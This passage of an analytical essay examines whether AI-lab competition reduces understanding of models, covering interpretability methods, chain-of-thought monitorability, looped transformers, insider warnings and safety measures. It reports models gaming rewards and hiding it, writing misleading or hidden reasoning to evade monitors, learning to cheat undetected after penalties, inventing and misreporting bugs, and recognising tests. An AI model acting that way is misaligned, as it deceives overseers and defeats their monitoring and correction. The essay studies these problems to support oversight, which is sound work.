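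The team's reasons were mostly technical. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and was disappointed with the results. It had expected a classifier built from interpretable features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was largely false. The features also reproduced a model's internal states only approximately, and the error showed no sign of disappearing. Ablation, in which a researcher removes part of a network, was unreliable because other parts can compensate. Most existing methods also worked poorly on large models that reason at length and carry out tasks on their own.

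Simple methods sometimes did better. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests fell to 0%, apparently because the model had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's internal states that corresponded to this recognition. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) used this example to argue for the new approach. The researchers had learned something important about the model's behaviour while understanding very little of how it worked.

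Google DeepMind's change of aim resembles the behavior in the formal models, where researchers in a hurry choose knowledge that is useful soon. The team wanted its work to be useful within about ten years, partly because it thought AGI might arrive in two to five years. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, an essay critical of the change, also notes that it is hard to win support for slow basic research when people expect powerful AI soon. If competition is bringing AGI closer, it contributed indirectly to the decision.

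But the team also wrote that it would want quick feedback even if AGI were 20 years away, because research progresses more slowly without it. The team didn't mention pressure from rival companies. A laboratory without competitors would also have had a reason to change course after disappointing results.

The change may still have a drawback. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be useful, and that asking for a payoff within ten years steers people away from such discoveries. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps. Both could be right, since a field can make steady practical progress and still miss a theory that would explain its subject as a whole.

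### Words a model has not written

Research on the internal workings of large models continued elsewhere. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, a way to list words that a model is disposed to say but has not written. They tested it on Anthropic's commercial models.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each token, its internal state is a long list of numbers that changes from layer to layer. Gurnee and colleagues measured how a small change in the state *h* at layer *ℓ* and token *t* affects the state in the last layer, at the same token and later ones. They averaged the result over a thousand prompts:

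*J*(*ℓ*) = average of ∂*h*(last layer, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*ℓ*, *t*), for *t*′ ≥ *t*

Multiplying a state by *J*(*ℓ*) estimates the state's usual effect on the last layer, where the model turns states into scores for words. The highest-scoring words form the reading. Averaging over many prompts separates a general disposition to say a word from the particular use of that word in one context.

In one example, a user mentions taking a dose of Tylenol and says the pain has gone. Partway through the user's message, before the model had begun to answer, the reading included "safe" when the dose was 1,000 milligrams and "dangerous" when it was 8,000 milligrams, a dangerous overdose.

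A harder test used a model researchers had trained to exploit biases in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 even for ordinary questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" They never appeared in a version without the hidden goal, and an older method found neither word in the same places or on the same prompts. This is impressive, but Gurnee and colleagues knew the goal and looked for those two words. An auditor who didn't know the goal might have overlooked them in a list that also contained "assistant" and "chat".

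Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens names only concepts that correspond to a single token. It also lists them without showing how they relate, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to several different thoughts. Readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and some readings from later layers make no sense. Well-practised behaviour can bypass the part of the computation that the lens reads. For these reasons, they don't claim that the lens is sufficient for monitoring a model.

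Interpretability has not stalled. A lens reading takes one matrix multiplication per layer, so a company could use it widely without much expense. But the researchers still don't know what causes a concept to enter the part of the computation they can read.

### How reasoning came to be readable

Chain of thought is readable largely by accident. Nearly all language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed number of layers. This limits how much reasoning a model can do between one token and the next. To reason further, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. A model multiplying 17 by 23 might write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 3 is 51, then add the two. Developers encouraged this because it produced better answers. People could read the steps because the models had learned to write from human text.

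The reasoning steps that AI models write out may not stay readable. In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues called chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents. The co-authors included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

Training that rewards only the final answer can make a model's reasoning harder to read, because it does not discourage a private shorthand that leads to correct answers as often as clear English does. DeepSeek ran into this problem with an early version of its R1 model, which mixed languages while reasoning. The company added a reward for keeping to one language and reported that performance fell slightly. DeepSeek was competing hard at the time, so companies in a race will sometimes accept slightly worse performance to keep reasoning legible, at least when users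 can see the text.

Cost is another threat, because every token uses computing power and developers therefore have a reason to reward shorter reasoning. Suppose a model normally writes 2,000 tokens to solve a problem, and training cuts this to 500 without reducing its accuracy. The company saves three quarters of the cost of reasoning. A human reader loses nothing if the missing 1,500 tokens were repetition, but loses the most important part if they included the step where the model considered breaking a rule.

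A company could also let the model do more of its reasoning in internal states, without writing it out. Chain of thought is informative because the model needs to reason in text, and this change would remove that need.

### Reasoning outside the text

OpenAI has taken a step in this direction. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* that part of GPT-6 Astra uses a looped transformer, which sends tokens through the same block of layers several times before the model writes anything. For example, a network with 60 layers normally performs 60 steps of computation per token. If a block of 20 layers runs five times instead of once, the network performs 140 steps, and the additional 80 produce no text to read.

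Kahn cites studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Business customers were complaining about their AI bills, so the savings would help a company compete. Hidden reasoning also makes it harder for a rival to train a cheaper model on the output. American companies have accused Chinese ones of this practice, which is called distillation.

The second motive comes directly from competition, but it doesn't require a design that the developer can't read. When OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, it withheld the full chain of thought from users, partly for competitive reasons, but kept it available for its own monitoring. Such secrecy affects outsiders' knowledge more than the developer's, while looping affects both.

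Pachocki replied that OpenAI had limited looping so that the model's reasoning would remain legible. Several critics worried less about Astra than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, pointed out that other companies might go further even if OpenAI does not. This is a common problem in a race, where each company may prefer readable models but be unwilling to sell them while its rivals sell less readable ones that are cheaper.

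OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra, released in September 2026, was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI described the decrease as "substantial" in the model card and reported it across most output lengths. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. It could sometimes avoid detection when OpenAI instructed it to. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages inside ordinary-looking text.

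The overview does not give a cause for the fall in monitorability. Looping is an obvious possible cause, but Astra also has greater control over its chain of thought, and a more capable model might control its text better whatever its design. Pachocki expected monitoring to become harder for reasons that don't depend on architecture. OpenAI could test whether looping is responsible by training a version of the model without loops and comparing the two. Until somebody does, the connection between the well-documented fall in monitorability and a money-saving design is a guess.

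OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. It may well behave better, but if the monitor relied partly on chain of thought, the drop could also have come from the chain of thought becoming less revealing.

### What a readable network costs

OpenAI has also built models at the opposite extreme, sacrificing efficiency to make the computation easier to follow. In an ordinary network, almost every neuron connects to many others, and the strengths of these connections are called weights. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained with most of their weights forced to be zero. After each training step, the researchers kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero,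 gradually increasing the share they removed. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 remained.

They trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could without spoiling its performance. The remaining part, called the circuit, was on average about 16 times smaller than the circuit in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. When they instead removed only the circuit, performance collapsed, which showed that the model relied on it for the task.

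The quotation-mark circuit was small enough to draw on one page. One neuron detected a quotation mark, and another recorded its type. A later part of the network located the earlier mark and copied its type to the end.

Gao and colleagues demonstrated understanding more convincingly with another circuit, which tracks how many brackets to close when one Python list is inside another. They found that their model did this by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. They predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability. Because the researchers knew the mechanism, they could predict a failure in conditions nobody had tested, which is what scientific understanding requires.

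Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and use as equally capable ordinary models. If an ordinary model cost $10 million to train, an equally capable sparse one would cost $1 billion to $10 billion at the same price of computing. Gao and colleagues expect better methods to narrow this gap, but they don't think sparse models of this kind will ever approach the efficiency of ordinary ones. They hope to build interpretable models as capable as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020.

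The explanations are still incomplete. The researchers needed about a day to interpret each circuit by hand, and the circuits for harder tasks were less tidy. They also had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond a few tens of millions of non-zero weights. But *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that people can explain a substantial share of the remaining weights one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

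Researchers might get some of the benefit of sparse models with less computing power. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translated between their internal states. They changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had appeared and translated that change across a bridge, which made the ordinary model much more likely to close with the other mark. They suggest using this method on a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception. This would require much less computing power than explaining a whole frontier model.

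Other researchers disagree about how expensive interpretability has to be. Bryon Aragam, quoted in *Can We Break Open AI's Black Box?*, thinks developers can build interpretability into a neural network of any size from the start. The Google DeepMind team acknowledged some progress on such designs but saw no sign that they would become cheap enough for frontier models. Aragam may be right in principle, but developers today have no frontier-scale example of such a design to copy.

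### When understanding pays

Competition can also give companies a reason to make models more interpretable. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage, especially in industries where customers need reasons for a decision. Mortgage lending is an example, because the law requires lenders to be able to explain their assessments. He said competitors who didn't want this to happen should invest more in interpretability too.

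Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all fund research on interpretability, and start-ups such as Goodfire sell interpretability tools. These companies also share much of their research. The review by Sharkey and colleagues had contributors from Google DeepMind, Goodfire and universities, and OpenAI released its sparse models for others to study. The reluctance to publish that Arora and colleagues would predict does not seem to have shut down the field, perhaps because most findings don't yet help a rival build a better product.

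Some interpretability findings improve models. Gurnee and colleagues used theirs to develop a new kind of training. They interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks, asked it to reflect on its principles, and trained it on suitable reflections. They then tested it, without asking for reflection, on tasks where an agent had failed to find a software bug and had invented one. On a scale from 0 (openly admitting the invention) to 1 (presenting it as real), the average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When the researchers removed the internal directions associated with ethical concepts, the score rose to 0.22. This is good evidence that the training worked for the reason they had proposed. The training also made the model a better product, because it was more honest.

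Interpretability research has also influenced the design of new networks. Around 2021, Anthropic researchers discovered induction heads, parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that the same word will follow it again. If an article has already mentioned Fred Weick, an induction head helps the model predict "Weick" the next time "Fred" appears. In 2022, Fu, Dao and colleagues found that a type of network that needs less computation did poorly on this kind of task. Understanding the mechanism helped them decide what to fix, and they designed a version called H3 that did better. But H3 was no easier to interpret than a transformer, so research like this can increase what systems do as well as what people know about them.

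Commercial demand also favours some explanations over others. A lender needs a defensible reason for refusing a mortgage, not an account of every computation behind the refusal. A company might therefore sell adequate explanations of individual decisions without being able to predict how its model would behave in an unfamiliar situation. For now, complaints about AI bills give developers a more immediate reason to make models cheaper than to make them easier to interpret.

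### Would a developer without rivals build clearer models?

No published study appears to compare the interpretability of similar models built under more and less competition. One indirect piece of evidence is Pythia, a family of language models released in 2023 by the non-profit group EleutherAI. EleutherAI built Pythia to help researchers study how language models develop, and was not trying to beat anyone to market, but it still used an ordinary transformer. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* used a small Pythia model as an example of a network whose individual weights are mostly hard to explain.

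This suggests that most of the opacity doesn't come from racing. But Pythia isn't completely independent of the race, because EleutherAI adopted a design that companies had already spent years improving, and researchers wanted to study models similar to those in commercial use. If the industry had invested as heavily in interpretable designs, EleutherAI might have had a better one to choose.

How much difference competition could make also depends on what developers must give up to make a model legible. Even a developer without rivals would very likely reject a sparse model that needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power. DeepSeek accepted a slight loss of performance for legibility even in a race. Competition should matter most between these extremes. In the earlier illustration of a race, a month's delay reduces the expected reward by about 0.8% for a lone developer and about 9% for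 a racer. If making a model easier to monitor took a month and added 5% to its value, only the lone developer would do it.

Looped transformers may fall in this range, because they save a lot of money but a company can still do without them. Researchers can therefore look for evidence that bears on Kokotajlo's worry about the precedent. If a laboratory rejected looping because it made models harder to monitor, then adopted it soon after losing customers to a cheaper looped model, that would be fairly direct evidence of a racing effect. If laboratories adopted looping at about the same rate whether or not they were losing customers, the savings alone would be a better explanation.

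## What scientists and AI engineers report

Laboratories rarely publish why they chose a design or a release date, but their staff may know. Sociologists have been asking scientists about their rivals since the 1960s.

### Scientists on their rivals

In *Competition in Science* (1974), the sociologist Warren Hagstrom reported a survey of well over a thousand American academic scientists. Nearly two thirds said another researcher had at some point published their results first.

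Hill and Stein found that structural biologists have about a 3% chance of being scooped between submitting a paper and publishing it. At that rate, a scientist who writes 35 papers has a 66% chance (1 − 0.97^35) of being scooped at least once. Most scientists can therefore report losing a race even if races are seldom lost. This may be one reason the biologists in Hill and Stein's survey put the risk as high as 27%.

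*The Perverse Effects of Competition on Scientists' Work and Relationships* (Anderson, Ronning and colleagues, 2007) deals more directly with rigour. It draws on focus groups with 51 early- and mid-career scientists. They said competition made researchers careless and less willing to share their methods, and that some sabotaged other people's attempts to use their work. Focus groups can show how people think competition does harm, but not how often it does. These scientists were talking about competition for grants and jobs, which isn't always a race.

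Hong and Walsh, in *For Money or Glory?* (2009), compared surveys of scientists from 1966 and 1998. One question was how safe they felt discussing their current work with others doing similar research. Scientists had become more secretive by 1998, especially in experimental biology, and those who worried more about competition tended to be more secretive. But secrecy limits what other people know more than it limits the scientists' own understanding.

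### Interviews with AI researchers

No published survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to ask AI engineers whether deadlines reduce their understanding of what they build. The AI Whistleblower Initiative has invited employees of six frontier laboratories to answer questions about how their employers manage risk, and plans to publish a report. It says it will not compare companies, which may encourage people to answer. However, a comparison between companies under more and less pressure would be the most useful result for studying racing.

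The best available substitute is a set of interviews about AI systems that could automate AI research. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who agreed. Seven worked at frontier laboratories, four had previously worked at one, and most of the others were academics. The table shows how many of the 25 transcripts contained each of four ideas.

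| Idea | Transcripts |
|---|---|
| AI development could outpace people's ability to understand or control it | 17 |
| Companies will keep their best research models to themselves to protect a competitive advantage | 12 |
| Companies will release such models because they need money | 10 |
| Commercial pressure could conflict with safety | 3 |

Many participants worried about a growing understanding gap, but few linked the danger to commercial pressure. This is only weak evidence against a racing effect, because none of the 14 main questions was about deadlines, rigour or competition. The three people in the last row may simply have been the ones who thought to mention commercial pressure. A single researcher also devised and applied the categories, so another reader might have counted differently.

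Field and colleagues quote only one participant on losing interpretability, a research scientist at a frontier laboratory. Asked what would show that AI was rapidly speeding up its own development, this researcher described three milestones:

- people can't understand how a model works at all
- a model no longer reasons in a readable chain of thought
- a model achieves things that people couldn't follow even if it tried its best to explain them

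The researcher did not blame competition for any of these. The first milestone seems closer if "how the model works" means its internal mechanisms, since Sharkey and colleagues had already written that developers almost never understand those.

### Warnings from inside the laboratories

Scientists and engineers blame racing much more often in public testimony. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research on training models there and at OpenAI. In an interview for NPR's *Former Anthropic researcher outlines threat of AI going rogue* (2026), he said that nobody yet knew how to control these systems safely, or whether researchers would solve the problem in time "if we keep racing". This resembles the earlier example in which rivals reach a given level of capability sooner and have less time to study the system on the way. His concern doesn't depend on anyone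 having cut safety research.

Another Anthropic researcher, quoted by Fortune (2026), said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. He also said researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". This suggests that their understanding is limited, since people who knew why a model misbehaved could probably do more than nudge it.

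The same month, Bilal Chughtai, one of Sharkey's co-authors on the review of mechanistic interpretability, announced that he had left Google DeepMind. He warned that AI could kill everyone and that people might be running out of time to prevent it (Wright, 2026, *‘Runaway Industrialization’ Could Make Earth Inhospitable, OpenAI Researcher Warns*). Researchers also told NPR that the leading companies focus too much on racing while safety falls behind (Huo, 2026, *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*).

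Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit, published longer interviews that September on frominside.ai. *Les chercheurs en IA mettent en garde les entreprises qui se précipitent*, a Reuters report by Seetharaman, describes videos of current and former staff. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, said that the laboratories are racing more or less blindfolded, and that nobody knows whether the result will be a cure for cancer or everybody's death. Interviewees also said that laboratories value people who build new models more than people who urge caution. If that affects promotions, careful researchers could lose influence without any manager deciding to neglect safety, much as they do in Tiokhin and colleagues' simulation.

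The most detailed report about unreleased models, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), was published on 24 November and cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely. Some want to stop training new models, while others think the problem can be fixed. Employees with direct knowledge of the models said they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

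Mills's sources also said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning entirely or write a misleading chain of thought to satisfy the people monitoring them. If the sources are right, monitorability has fallen further than OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra, in which the company found no sign of hidden messages. Outsiders can't check these claims because they have no access to the models.

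The article mostly attributes these problems to the technology. In reinforcement learning, a more capable model finds more ways to earn rewards by cheating. A developer without rivals would face the same problems, although it could spend more time looking for a solution before training a stronger model.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits on AI development, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous* (2026). Progress beyond those limits would depend on how well laboratories understand their models' behaviour. He seems to think that this understanding could fall behind AI development, and that one company acting alone is not enough to prevent it.

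### Unsafe is not the same as unexplained

Most of this testimony is about danger rather than understanding. An engineer can understand a system thoroughly and still think it unsafe, as a chemist might with a new explosive. A chess program is fairly harmless even if nobody can explain its moves. Coxon's and Chughtai's warnings therefore don't show how well either man thinks laboratories understand their models. The claim about hidden reasoning is more relevant, because hidden reasoning makes a model harder to explain as well as harder to control.

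The alarm in September also had causes other than haste. In NPR's *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat*, Brumfiel (2026) traced it mainly to the July attack on Hugging Face and to the rapid improvement of AI systems, partly because AI now helps to train better AI. The attack showed that OpenAI had failed to predict what its agents would do, which is a failure of scientific understanding, but it did not show that more time would have prevented that failure.

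### Who speaks and who stays silent

Insiders know things that outsiders can't see, but journalists mostly hear from those with complaints. Suppose the frontier laboratories employ 10,000 people and 5% of them think their employer is reckless. A reporter could find two dozen of those 500 people without much trouble, and might write almost the same article if the share were 80%.

SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade acknowledges approaching people through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are over-represented. Palisade had published 12 of the 22 interviews it recorded. It also says it broadly agrees with Coxon, so it already had a view when it chose whom to approach.

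The same Czech article describes a broader survey by AI Impacts, a research group, which collected answers in December 2024. The 1,489 people who answered a question about human extinction or similarly severe and permanent harm gave a median probability of 10%. Only about a tenth of those contacted took part, so the survey may also suffer from self-selection. Still, the survey and the "Pacing the Frontier" letter both suggest that worry about AI extends well beyond the people who resign or talk to reporters. More than 1,000 research staff at frontier companies had signed the letter, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic Insiders Casually Admit AI Could “Kill All Humans”*.

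The same people may have spoken to several reporters, so the sources in different articles should not be added together. *The New York Times* spoke to a dozen employees for an article that The Straits Times republished as *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*, and some of them could be among Mills's two dozen. *The New York Times* also saw messages that Anthropic employees wrote to one another after Coxon resigned. One employee wrote that Coxon had made public "what we've all been saying". These messages are useful because the employees were not writing for the press, though "all" is probably an exaggeration.

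Fear of losing a job can keep critics quiet. In October 2026, three safety researchers dismissed by OpenAI said their departure could discourage staff from raising concerns or working with independent experts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (2026). The three have a grievance against the company, but their point is reasonable whatever the reason for their dismissal, so silence from the remaining staff is poor evidence that those staff are content.

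Some people suspect that these warnings are advertising, since a dangerous product sounds powerful. Sceptics among Field's interviewees noted that laboratories have reason to exaggerate their capabilities to investors. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers of her Palisade interview to be suspicious, because a laboratory pays her. But advertising would not explain why Coxon resigned, or why employees accuse their own executives of being out of touch.

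Not every insider wants to slow down. In August 2026, Anthropic said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if the safeguards in a 186-page report were followed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Just over two weeks later, it announced that it had paused some of its riskier training. Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wrote that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast, and that he was "honestly not sure", according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026).

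### The objection that there is no race

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) reject the idea of an AI race altogether, arguing mainly against the belief that the United States must beat China. Unlike the race to the Moon, competition in AI has no finish line. A lead is also hard to keep, because knowledge leaks. OpenAI said little about its methods when it released its o1 reasoning model in September 2024, but the release proved that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

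They acknowledge that some leads last for decades, as with stealth aircraft, where a rival needs factories and know-how as well as ideas. An AI system that could improve itself might also create a lasting lead, but they doubt it because returns in technology usually diminish. They also expect hardware, industrial capacity and electricity to become the main limits on progress, and America's competitors may have an advantage in these areas.

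This is a good argument against expecting a permanent victory, but a race, as defined here, only requires a larger reward for finishing first. Suppose a new capability earns its developer an extra $500 million a month until rivals copy it. If copying takes four months, being first is worth $2 billion, which is enough to make a company hurry.

Companies may also overestimate the reward, just as biologists overestimate what they lose by coming second. Arbel and Tokson accept that countries that believe they are in a race can act as if they are, since each treats the other's investment as a threat and invests more. They also expect this to harm safety by rewarding speed over caution. Their argument therefore gives people a reason to stop racing, but it doesn't show that racing has no effect.

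They also say that a race can give laboratories an "alibi" for neglecting safety, a point that bears on all the testimony. Coxon told NPR that the reasoning resembles the pursuit of the ring of power in *The Lord of the Rings*. A company sees a rival reaching for the ring, decides that nobody can stop it, and concludes that it has to get there first and do so safely. The company can then present its own decision to build as one its rival forced on it.

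Developers have another reason for building that doesn't depend on rivals. NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans* explains that some believe they can't learn to make dangerous AI safe without building it, just as engineers can't fully test a spacecraft without going to space. The F-1 engine supports this argument, since its designers learned a great deal by firing it. But the argument only justifies building a model to study, not training a stronger one before the study is finished.

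Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks companies exaggerate how much they depend on one another and could stop on their own. The pauses of 2026 suggest he is at least partly right. A longer pause would be a bigger sacrifice, and companies fear that agreeing on one could break competition law. But if a laboratory rewards people who build models more than people who urge caution, as Palisade's interviewees say, it could change that without waiting for others.

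## Which measures protect rigour during a race

Most measures that protect rigour need help from journals, funders, rivals or governments, although a laboratory can decide for itself whom to promote. Some measures make coming first less valuable, and some require a team to show evidence before it proceeds. Others let outsiders inspect the work, slow everyone down, or reward explanation directly. Most protect reliable results or disclosure, and very few require anyone to find out why a system works.

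### Making second place worth more

In January 2018 the journal *PLOS Biology* formally adopted "scoop protection", a promise to consider a scooped team's paper if the team submits it within six months of the rival's publication or preprint. The editors explained in *The importance of being second* (2018) that a result is more credible when two groups find it independently. They preferred this accidental replication to replication organised afterwards, often at high cost. PLOS's *making strides in research reporting* (2021) notes that the publisher extended the policy to all its journals in 2020. *eLife* has a similar policy, and Hill and Stein quote its explanation that fear of being scooped has led researchers to rush studies into print without the necessary controls.

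Scoop protection should reduce haste by reducing what scientists expect to lose. In the earlier illustration, if the share of the reward a scientist expected to keep after losing rose from 41% to 60%, the scientist would work for 1.79 years instead of 1.28, and quality would rise from 0.72 to 0.83. The policy might work even if it barely changed the real rewards, because structural biologists already overestimate how much they lose by coming second.

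No published study appears to have measured whether these policies make anyone work longer or more carefully. The effect may well be small, because scientists who lose a race mainly miss out on a place in a leading journal, and one publisher's promise doesn't help someone who was hoping for a different journal. The six-month limit could also cause some haste, since a team that needs another year when its rival publishes would have to hurry to use the protection. *PLOS Biology* says it may still consider papers submitted after the limit.

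In engineering, a large customer can reward more than one competitor by buying from several suppliers, much as journals can by sharing out the credit. Governments did this in 2020 when they ordered COVID-19 vaccines from several developers, so a company could finish second and still sell its doses.

Funders can also pay people who have little interest in being first. The best evidence that this helps is Hill and Stein's comparison with structural genomics groups, whose work declined less steeply in quality as proteins became more important. They suggest funding more projects that share credit across the whole group, such as the Human Genome Project. But that project still ended up in a race after a private company, Celera, set out in 1998 to sequence the genome sooner. Public funding can make losing a race less painful, but it can't stop a rival from appearing.

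UChicago Harris reports that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues used a model to predict that a government AI project that put safety ahead of speed would encourage private competitors to be more cautious too. To study systems comparable to a frontier laboratory's, such a project would also need computing power on a similar scale.

### Choosing the test before seeing the result

Two of the experiments described earlier, Tiokhin and Derex's tile game and Frey's sampling game, were registered reports, which a journal accepts before the researchers collect any data. Because the journal agrees to publish whatever the result, researchers gain nothing by searching for a flattering analysis and have less to fear from a rival publishing first.

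Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared how often psychology papers confirmed the first hypothesis they tested.

| | Papers | First hypothesis confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary papers | 152 | 96% |
| Registered reports | 71 | 44% |

It is hard to believe the 96%. Suppose that half of the hypotheses psychologists test are true, that a study has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and that it has a 5% chance of finding one that isn't there. Psychologists would then confirm

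0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 42.5%

of their hypotheses. To reach 96% honestly, they would have to test almost nothing but true hypotheses, with studies that almost never missed an effect.

The format may not explain the whole difference. Researchers chose it themselves, and many of the registered reports were replications, which people often attempt because they doubt the original finding. But other evidence also favours the format. In *Initial evidence of research quality of registered reports compared with the standard publishing model*, Soderberg and colleagues (2021) asked researchers to judge both kinds of paper. The registered reports scored clearly higher for rigour and about the same for novelty and creativity.

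Registered reports are less useful for explanation. They establish whether a prediction came true, not why, and they suit people who already know what they want to test. An engineer trying to understand why something works usually starts without a hypothesis, though she could register a test of her explanation once she had one.

A developer could borrow part of the idea by deciding in advance which test results would stop a release. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's training guidelines, published in September 2026, similarly recommend tracking whether models recognise tests and setting thresholds at which this would block them from going further. Writing a threshold down makes it harder to change, but a company under pressure can still change it if nobody outside knows what it was.

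### Arguing that a system is safe

Safety cases put the burden of proof on the developer. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or release. In its September guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes them harder to write than in aviation or nuclear power.

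The guidelines don't cover the use of finished models, inside the company or outside it. This matters because *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as applying only to a particular setting. An argument that a model is safe in a sealed test environment gives very little reason to think the same model is safe with access to a company's email.

A safety case can rest entirely on tests and containment, but understanding makes some of its arguments much stronger. OpenAI relies on several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others may still prevent harm. Suppose a model has to get past three safeguards, each of which fails 10% of the time. If the failures are unrelated, all three fail together 0.1% of the time. If a single ability, such as recognising when people are watching, defeats all three, they fail together 10% of the time. Testing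 each safeguard separately would give the same results in both cases, but a developer who knew why each one failed could tell which figure was right. Testing all three together would also help, but it would cover only the situations the testers thought to try.

Safety cases can also become mere paperwork. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died, although the fleet had a recent safety case. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the case was full of errors and had missed the danger. He blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Nobody involved was racing a competitor, whereas a laboratory with a release date has an extra reason to accept a weak argument. OpenAI also judges the safety cases it writes. Its own Safety Advisory Group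 may review these decisions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

The September guidelines also contain a much more specific rule that automated graders should not see a model's chain of thought when they score its work during training. If a grader penalises a model for writing that it plans to cheat, training may teach the model to keep cheating without writing down the plan.

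In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, OpenAI researchers Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating. In one comparison, a monitor that read the model's chain of thought caught about 95% of the cheating, while a monitor that saw only its actions caught about 60%. The researchers then penalised the model for thoughts about cheating. The model cheated less at first, but with further training it learned to cheat without mentioning it in its chain of thought.

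This rule suits a race because it takes hardly any time to follow, although a company does give up a quick way to make its model look better behaved. However, the rule removes only one of the pressures on chain of thought. A company can still reward shorter reasoning or adopt looped transformers. Even if the rule works, it preserves text that helps people monitor a model but doesn't explain the computation behind the text.

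### Letting outsiders inside

Outsiders can't tell whether a laboratory follows its own rules unless the laboratory gives them access. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* reports that in September 2026 Amodei promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access to Anthropic, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same.

Two reviews suggest that such access is useful. That summer, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher into OpenAI for three weeks and found the weaknesses in its monitoring described earlier. At Anthropic, METR examined internal data and interviewed staff. It made an estimate that the public would not have found in system cards: the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety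 concerns*.

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a larger set of pilots with four organisations. The table combines the terms from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, plus details that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

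| Evaluator | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models undermine safeguards, and whether anyone could detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no publication of results about internal-only models |
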